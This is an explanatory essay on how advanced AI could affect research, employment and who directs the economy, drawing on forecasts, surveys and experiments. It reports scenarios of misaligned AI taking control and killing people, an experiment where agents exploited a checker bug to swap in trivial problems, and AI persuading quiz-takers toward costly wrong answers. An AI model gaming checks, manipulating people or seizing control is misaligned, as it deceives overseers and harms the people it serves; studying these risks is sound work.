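Judging what to try next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest what to do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. AI seems to be improving at research judgement, but in early 2026 it was still well behind good researchers at their best. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put the newer Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

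Anthropic argues that research will accelerate even if AI never learns good judgement. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and AI makes the other 95% instantaneous, research goes twenty times as fast. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the remaining human work limits the speed. Human review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development and people still choose the directions. Jack Clark, one of its founders, goes further in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he puts the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

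### Why Narayanan doubts that employment would end suddenly

In the July 2026 keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan accepts that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement within a year, but thinks people wrongly assume that three other things would follow: AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A company could achieve any one of these without the others.

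The claim that an AI has built its own successor could also mean very different things. At one extreme, a model makes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works, a more elaborate form of something software has done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas go into AI. Narayanan expects the near-term version to improve mainly what a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. AI's successes in mathematics don't settle whether it can go further, because a computer can check a proof but can't easily check whether a research programme is worth pursuing.

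Some obstacles are also outside the laboratory. A new medicine often needs trials with thousands of people, which can take 10 to 15 years, and even with better software, researchers must wait five years to measure five-year survival. Anthropic agrees that most people would still experience change only as fast as such bottlenecks allow, even if research ran at the speed of computers.

This is a good argument against unemployment arriving soon after a laboratory announcement, but it is less convincing about the following decade. Drug trials limit how fast medicines reach patients, but they don't protect the jobs of the people who write the protocols, analyse the data and file the applications. Narayanan's distinction between the four kinds of progress shows that superintelligence doesn't follow automatically from self-improvement. Whether it would follow in practice depends on how much of good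 research can be checked.

### Losing direction to misaligned systems

Superintelligence could come to direct the economy by taking control against people's wishes. Developers train AI to produce good results, but they can't directly confirm what goals a system has learned. If AI designs its successor, a small error can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic warns that, as this repeats, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less well understood, until people lose control.

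*AI 2027* tells this as a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals instead of the company's. The successor's advice is excellent, so officials give it more and more authority. It builds an economy of robots and, once it no longer needs people, kills them. In the "slowdown" ending, the company regains control of its AI. People still direct the economy, but only a small group of executives and officials controls the superintelligence. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

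The race ending requires a lot to go wrong. The AI's goals have to conflict with people's, its developers have to miss or ignore this, and governments have to let it run factories and armies before they discover the conflict. Competition makes the last more plausible, because each side fears the other will hand over control first. But the scenario is an argument about what could happen, and its detail doesn't make it more likely.

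### Losing direction because nobody needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that doesn't require any machine to disobey people. They start from the idea that firms and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. An employer who treats workers badly loses them, a shop that sells what nobody wants goes bankrupt, and a government that ruins its taxpayers runs out of money. Votes and consumer choices work alongside this dependence to keep institutions serving people.

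The process begins with ordinary business decisions. A firm replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper, then replaces managers because they slow the AI down. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) reports an early version of this pressure at Anthropic, where one of the largest tasks is working out how people can get out of the AI's way. A firm that keeps its staff and managers loses business to competitors that replace them. As wages shrink, workers can buy less, and firms do better by selling to the owners of capital and to other firms. A power company, for example, might earn more from a data centre than from a town.

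Governments also come to depend less on people. More of their revenue comes from AI companies and less from taxes on wages, so they have less to gain from educating people and keeping them healthy. AI does the work of officials, police and soldiers, who could once have refused an order. A general strike would no longer shut down the economy. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and conversation that people get, and competition favours whatever holds their attention.

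Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich firms lobby for laws that suit them, and opponents of those laws have to organise through media that AI runs. A country that restricts AI risks falling behind its rivals. Eventually, without anyone having decided to deprive them, people may be unable to secure even the food and energy they need.

This argument doesn't depend on misalignment in the usual sense, because it could hold even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked. In a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would lose their influence in this way if it cost little to make AI reliably serve its user. They could ask their own AI to warn them of the danger, and have it vote their shares or lobby on their behalf. Greenblatt is more worried about a few people using obedient AI to seize power. The answer to this criticism is that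 a warning doesn't remove competitive pressure. A shareholder who understands the danger and insists on human managers may still lose money to shareholders who don't insist. People would have to agree on rules, though good AI advice could help them do that too.

Institutions also serve people for reasons other than depending on them. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and have families who care about them. Norway stayed a democracy after growing rich from oil, while the rulers of several other oil states have used the money to avoid answering to taxpayers. Norway's institutions were strong before the oil arrived, so a country's laws and habits at the time of automation may matter a great deal. But both examples come from states that still rely on human officials and soldiers, so they don't show what would happen in a state that no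 longer needed people.

Narayanan agrees that it would be dangerous for AI to direct the economy, but wants policy to prevent it and thinks that safety researchers who treat it as inevitable have given up too early. In Narayanan's view, if AI owned companies and hired and fired people, the consequences for dignity and democracy would be catastrophic even if the AI were aligned. Clark forecasts that autonomous companies will be earning tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, which would leave little time to put such policy in place.

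### Superintelligence that runs the economy for people

Others think a superintelligence might run the economy better than people do. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes, as one of several possibilities, an economy of AI systems that gives resources to people. The systems would decide what to reward, using judgements that ultimately derive from human values. Anthropic also says that well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have failed to solve, or might be wise enough to stop developing more powerful AI if they couldn't solve them.

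A superintelligent planner that understood every supply chain could avoid a great deal of waste, and it wouldn't need to favour relatives or win elections. But people would be like children who live well under a rich and honest trustee they can't dismiss. Even a superintelligence with good values would have to decide how much to give to people alive now and how much to invest for later generations, and people disagree about such questions. People would still hold final authority if they could overrule its answers. Otherwise, they would be relying on its values staying good through every later version.

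The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a future in which people stay in charge for longer. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and every person receives a share of the new wealth through a Citizen's Dividend.

### Growth, income and decisions

Even with the delay, world output in *AI 2040* grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, and the average person's real wealth grows by the same factor. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the middle of the decade. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between such figures and conventional forecasts largely to different assumptions. AI researchers tend to expect AGI, while most economists consider only the abilities of recent models. According to Davidson and colleagues, even AGI produces explosive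 growth only if the returns are large enough.

Wages matter little in these forecasts. People's income depends on whether someone gives them a share of output, and total growth is a poor guide to that. Suppose people consume 60% of output today. If gradual disempowerment cut their share to 1% while output grew fiftyfold, they would consume about a sixth less than they do now. The rest of the output would go into data centres, power plants and other things needed to run the machines.

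Who makes the decisions also depends on how superintelligence comes to direct the economy. A misaligned superintelligence would take over the roles of owner, manager and regulator. With gradual disempowerment, people could remain owners and regulators in name long after they had lost the ability to act as such. Under a benevolent superintelligence, people might be treated generously but hold none of the three roles.

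### The accounting firm

Under this view, a more capable AI takes over management of the firm every few months, and each version writes the specification for the next. Most of the firm's clients are companies that AI also runs, and their accounts are too complicated for any person to follow. The firm drops its last human clients because they keep asking for explanations.

The owner still receives dividends, but they shrink each year. Rival firms reinvest all their profits in compute, and the AI manager advises the owner to do the same. The firm will lose its clients if the owner refuses, and will grow but pay no dividends if the owner agrees. The regulator's AI approves thousands of audits a day. It recommends abolishing the human signature, which adds a day to each audit and has never changed a result.

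A benevolent superintelligence might close the firm, since it could read every company's records itself and would not need an auditor. The owner and the thirty former staff would then receive the same public dividend, worth many times their old salaries, for as long as the superintelligence kept paying it.

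## Whether AI can far exceed people who work with AI

In its account of how AI could take over the economy, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI can become far more capable than any person. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use AI, because people will have it too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. If a person using AI can always do whatever AI can do alone, the idea of superintelligence is of little use for forecasting the economy.

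Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, people need to improve AI's results, not just match them, to keep their jobs. Suppose an AI working alone gets 95 of every 100 audits right. If an accountant using the AI also gets 95 right, the firm gains no accuracy by paying for both. If the two together get 99 right, the accountant is worth hiring whenever four bad audits would cost more than the salary.

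### Tools, speed and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence isn't well defined across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They therefore object to the common picture that ranks species by intelligence and puts future AI far beyond people. They would look instead at people's power over their environment. People have changed little biologically since prehistory, yet their tools and knowledge now let them alter the planet's climate. In their view, AI would be one more tool that adds to people's abilities.

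In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where a person working with a machine can hardly do better than play its moves. They attribute this to the machine's speed, which they think matters in few real jobs. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

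In many other tasks, they expect AI to run into irreducible error, which comes from randomness in the world. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows how this works. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

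$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Skill can reduce the error in a forecaster's probabilities, but not the uncertainty of the event itself. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 65% has an expected score of 0.2125, so even a perfect AI could improve on that person's score by only about 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people are already near this limit in forecasting and persuasion, which feature in many hopes and fears about AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

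The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits forecast as well as anyone could. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", who did better, and teams and weighting methods later did better still. Evolution also did not select people for accurate forecasting. The Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement.

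The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. For someone who has read the early returns, the same candidate might have a 95% chance of winning, which lowers the expected error of a perfect forecast from 0.21 to 0.0475. An AI that reads more than any person can therefore forecast better even if its judgment is no better.

### The argument from supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a spoof dated 1 April, is the AI Futures Project's favourite reply to the idea that superintelligence is incoherent. It gives seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "larger" has no clear meaning, since it might refer to height, weight or volume. Another is that people can become as large as they like by standing on one another's shoulders or wearing a thick sweater. A third is that a machine and a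 human together will always be larger than the machine alone.

The AI Futures Project points out that a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, because a comparison can be clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in close ones. But the spoof doesn't show that AI will become an extreme case. A jet is larger than a person on almost every measure, while today's AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

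The joke about a machine and a human together also shows a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Adding a person to a machine always increases the total size, but it can make the pair less capable than the AI alone if the person overrules correct answers.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that people with better tools keep raising the standard AI has to beat. In the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this problem, the paper compares superintelligence with a fixed group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. By this definition, a superintelligence would reliably beat the group at virtually every task, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

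They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people no longer improves its performance. They reject it, partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results they found worthwhile. But it is the more useful test for forecasts about jobs, because it measures what an employer would gain by hiring someone.

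### Forecasting tests

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that pit AI systems, or bots, against a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions. It combined those bots' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and did the same with the professionals' forecasts.

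The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

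This test meets most of the prediction's terms. It compares AI with a team of trained people, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, notes that professional forecasters use language models too. The tournament therefore comes close to comparing AI with people who have AI's help, although the scores don't show how much help they used. Its main shortcoming is that the questions cover business, science and sport as well as geopolitics.

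The prediction holds so far, because AI has caught up with people but not surpassed them. But a tie doesn't show that both teams have reached the limit of what anyone can know, since bots that were improving quickly would also tie with people before taking the lead. If the gap stayed near zero for a few more seasons, that would be good evidence for irreducible error. A steady lead for the bots would refute the prediction.

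ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters in overall accuracy (p = 0.41) and ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

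The human forecasts date from July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, and that few of the questions concern novel geopolitical situations. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are sound. Because the prediction was about teams, the ForecastBench result is weak evidence about it. Good Judgment also cited the large lead that Metaculus's professionals then had, but that lead has since disappeared.

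On market questions, ForecastBench shows many entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged.

| Forecasts on market questions | Score (always answering 50% scores 50) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
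| The price itself, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest. Most of the AI systems on ForecastBench would have done better by copying the market, so most of the leaderboard is of little use to a firm that wants to forecast better than the market.

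AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they came first, second and fifth in the season that ended in September. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the competition rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favours a machine that constantly checks the news.

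Speed seems to matter more here than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time for a full analysis, but AI can do one.

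AI's speed also makes its forecasts cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. A firm that wants a forecast for every client will buy the cheaper one even if it is only as accurate as the other. Professional forecasters could therefore lose most of their work even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of forecasting.

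### Persuasion against a person's interest

The evidence on persuasion is thinner, because researchers can't ethically persuade people to do things that would ruin them. In one test in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In another, the AI tried to persuade participants to give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity anyway, and that neither test shows that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

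*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment closer to what the prediction describes. People took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them through live chat. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the goal was to get a wrong answer, the AI succeeded about 46% of the time and the human persuaders about 35%. These wrong answers reduced the quiz takers' earnings.

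AI clearly beat ordinary people here, which goes against the prediction. But the prediction is about trained human persuaders, and these were untrained. The quiz takers also lost only small sums, on questions where they had little reason to distrust advice. Getting a finance director to wire a million dollars to a stranger is much harder, and the right comparison group would be skilled fraudsters. The AI Futures Project argues that someone who had only ever met people from their own village couldn't have predicted the charisma of Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs. That is a reason to doubt that the best human persuaders are as persuasive as anything can be, but it isn't evidence that AI has surpassed them.

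### What a person adds to AI

The most direct evidence on whether people improve AI's results comes from experiments that test people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

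The results behind the average vary with whether people or the AI are better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI knew when to ignore it, while people who were worse overruled it too often.

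A trial with doctors found the same problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who used only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in using it, so training might close some of the gap. The cases were also already written up, so the trial didn't test examining a patient or deciding what to ask.

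By contrast, *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This result doesn't show that people make an AI's forecasts more accurate.

These results are evidence against the idea that a person with AI will always do at least as well as AI alone, but they don't show that people have nothing to add. Most of the experiments used older systems and asked people to review every answer, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider a poor way to supervise AI. A person might add more by handling only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. But the experiments suggest that human review becomes less useful as AI improves, unless people can tell which of its answers are wrong.

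### Mathematics and decisions nobody can check

AI's most striking successes of 2026 came in mathematics, which neither of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions covers. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked it. Earlier in the summer, top forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the prize problems in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI has also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated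 mathematical manuscripts.

People did contribute, since mathematicians had stated the problem precisely and OpenAI chose to work on it. How much more they contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of the harder case, with no outside force, produced with a lot of help from AI. That is the kind of partnership Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, although it doesn't show that AI alone would have failed.

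Mathematics has no irreducible error, since a proof is either valid or it isn't. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and a computer can reject the failures, but the checking has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents, although some tried to report the cheating.

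Business decisions are much harder to check. If an accounting firm opens a second office and loses money, it never learns what would have happened without the office. To decide, the firm needs a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen under each choice. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI has improved but is still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

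The mathematical results show that AI can beat the best experts at very hard intellectual work, but they are weak evidence about management. They apply best to business tasks whose answers are easy to test, such as writing software, planning delivery routes or reconciling accounts.

### Whether progress stops near human level

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if groups of AI systems are counted. A company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better computers, and let thousands of copies share their experience. Even if each copy were only as capable as an average person, millions of them together might outperform any human organisation. This argument is strongest for work that can be divided up. A million average auditors could check every invoice in the country, but they might all miss a new kind of fraud.

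Theory also gives reasons to doubt a ceiling. Researchers have defined an ideal agent, called AIXI, that does better on average across all computable tasks than any other agent, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run it, but programs can approximate it more closely as they get more computing power. Nothing in the theory makes human ability a natural stopping point. But it doesn't show that going much further is practical, because simple versions of these programs need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement.

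The best argument for a ceiling near human level is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained on just as much text, but only on knowledge from before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AI might therefore master everything people know but be unable to form the new concepts it needs to go further. The 2026 proofs don't settle this, because they answer questions that people had asked in terms that people had invented. But systems that learn by experiment might overcome the barrier, and it would limit each AI more than a large group of them.

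A related difficulty is that developers improve AI by scoring its answers, and once those answers are better than any expert's, people may not be able to tell which are best. This problem is smallest in mathematics and greatest in areas like corporate strategy, so AI could far exceed people in some kinds of work while staying close to them in others. Slow physical experiments and the falling returns to intelligence that Kording and Marinescu describe could also limit what more capable AI achieves.

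Even if AI's abilities reached a ceiling, falling computing costs could still let it replace workers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. At that rate, an AI that never became better than a good accountant could still replace one, unless the accountant caught mistakes that the AI missed.

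## How far employment falls when forecasters assume very capable AI

Even if AI can do an accountant's work for less than an accountant's salary, total employment still depends on how quickly firms adopt it, what new jobs appear, and whether people who lose one job can find another. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues report forecasts of how AI will affect US employment from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026.

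The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups. This changed most results little but made the long-range employment forecasts more extreme.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Respondents first gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best match AI's abilities in 2030.

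| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance software engineer, paralegal or customer service agent; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

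AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people. The researchers also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and technical problems could delay the use of AI that already had these abilities.

Respondents then forecast economic growth and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults working or looking for work. That share was about 62% in early 2026. The table gives median forecasts, and the brackets show the range that the typical respondent was 80% sure would contain the actual figure.

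| | Annual growth, five years to 2030 | Annual growth, five years to 2050 | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall forecast | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% | 61% | 58.3% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 59% | 55% (45.5–61) |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters, rapid scenario | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 59% | 54.6% |
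| Public, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 60.6% | 57.7% |

Only part of the fall in participation is due to AI. Economists expect the rate to drop to 59.2% by 2050 even in the slow scenario, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 percentage points to AI. There are about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, so that is roughly 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

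Even if AI progresses slowly, the economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be three points below the official projection. The Congressional Budget Office projects about 62.2%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

They also expect unemployment of 6% in 2050 in the rapid scenario (AI experts expect 8%). This is compatible with a large loss of jobs because only people who are looking for work count as unemployed. A paralegal who gives up after a year of rejections leaves the labour force. Combining the median forecasts gives a rough estimate that 52% of adults would have jobs in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 56% in the slow one, a difference of about one job in twelve.

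The loss is so small partly because the economists expect slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, generative AI can outperform every freelance software engineer by 2030, yet they expect it to assist with only 24% of working hours that year and 62% in 2050. In their written comments, they compared AI to electricity and the personal computer, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest the loss may also be small because respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

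The economists expect larger changes in how income and wealth are distributed. In the rapid scenario, labour's share of income falls from about 55% to 45% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. The median household's real income still rises, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts might give different forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are.

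Some of the variance exists within each scenario, because growth could turn out high or low even if everyone knew how capable AI would be. The rest comes from the difference between scenarios. If the rapid scenario has probability $p$, and average growth in it is $d$ percentage points higher than in the others, the difference between scenarios contributes

$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

For growth in 2030, the economists put $p$ at 0.14 and $d$ is about 1, so this part is about 0.12. The total variance is 2.2, so uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for only about 5% of it. Each part can be split again into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists.

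| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree far more about what a given level of AI would do than about how soon it will arrive, but most of the variance in their forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists and AI experts also have similar views on the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI experts give the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and economists give them 61%.

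But the result depends on whom the researchers asked. The pace of AI accounts for little of the variance partly because these economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If they expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, as some forecasters of explosive growth do, $d$ would be about 28 and the pace of AI would account for nearly all the variance.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. Two people who both assumed rapid progress could also have imagined very different machines. Karger and colleagues think these differences had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

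### How far the rapid scenario goes

The rapid scenario easily meets RAND's definition of human-level AI, because its machines outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It goes further in research, where AI does years of work in months or even days. But most of its examples describe AI at the level of a very good professional, such as the author of a prize-winning book or a highly competent chief executive, whereas a superintelligence would outperform whole organisations.

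The scenario sets no upper limit, so it could include such a system, but respondents didn't have to assume one. It also describes AI only in 2030, so anyone forecasting participation in 2050 had to guess what another twenty years of progress would bring.

The survey therefore doesn't test whether superintelligence would nearly eliminate paid work, as it does in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. All of the groups do reject the weaker claim that AI better than people at most tasks would put most people out of work within twenty years. The researchers asked about output, work and incomes, but not about who would be in charge.

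### What economists and the public want done

Economists and the public make fairly similar forecasts but want different policies. About 72% of economists support retraining for displaced workers, with grants of up to $25,000 a year for two years. The public also likes retraining, but it supports broader measures more than economists do. A federal job guarantee has the support of 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month has the support of 47.9% and 37.4%.

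Economists in the survey don't judge policies only by their effect on employment. Most oppose the job guarantee, although they expect it to raise participation more than any of the other five policies. They expect more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on participation, but 62.3% support it, some because they think it would stabilise society.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect retraining, their favourite policy, to raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030, which is less than half the gap between the rapid and slow scenarios. Several doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI was improving. The economists gave their policy preferences without assuming any particular scenario, so they might well support stronger measures if they knew that rapid progress was coming.

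### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues' respondents each had their own way of estimating the number of jobs from AI's abilities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the Anthropic Institute paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, uses a single model, so readers can see which assumptions matter. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to its three scenarios.

The model divides jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ about 62% of US workers. All other jobs, such as construction and personal care, form the second group. AI affects only the cognitive group. The amount of work done with AI is the share of tasks it can help with, multiplied by how often people use AI for those tasks. AI can help a worker or replace one. When it replaces a worker, the pay for that task goes to the owners of the machines.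 Displaced workers look for jobs mostly in the second group, where employers are hiring but want different skills.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
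| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Cognitive workers lose 31% of their total pay, other workers gain about as much, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

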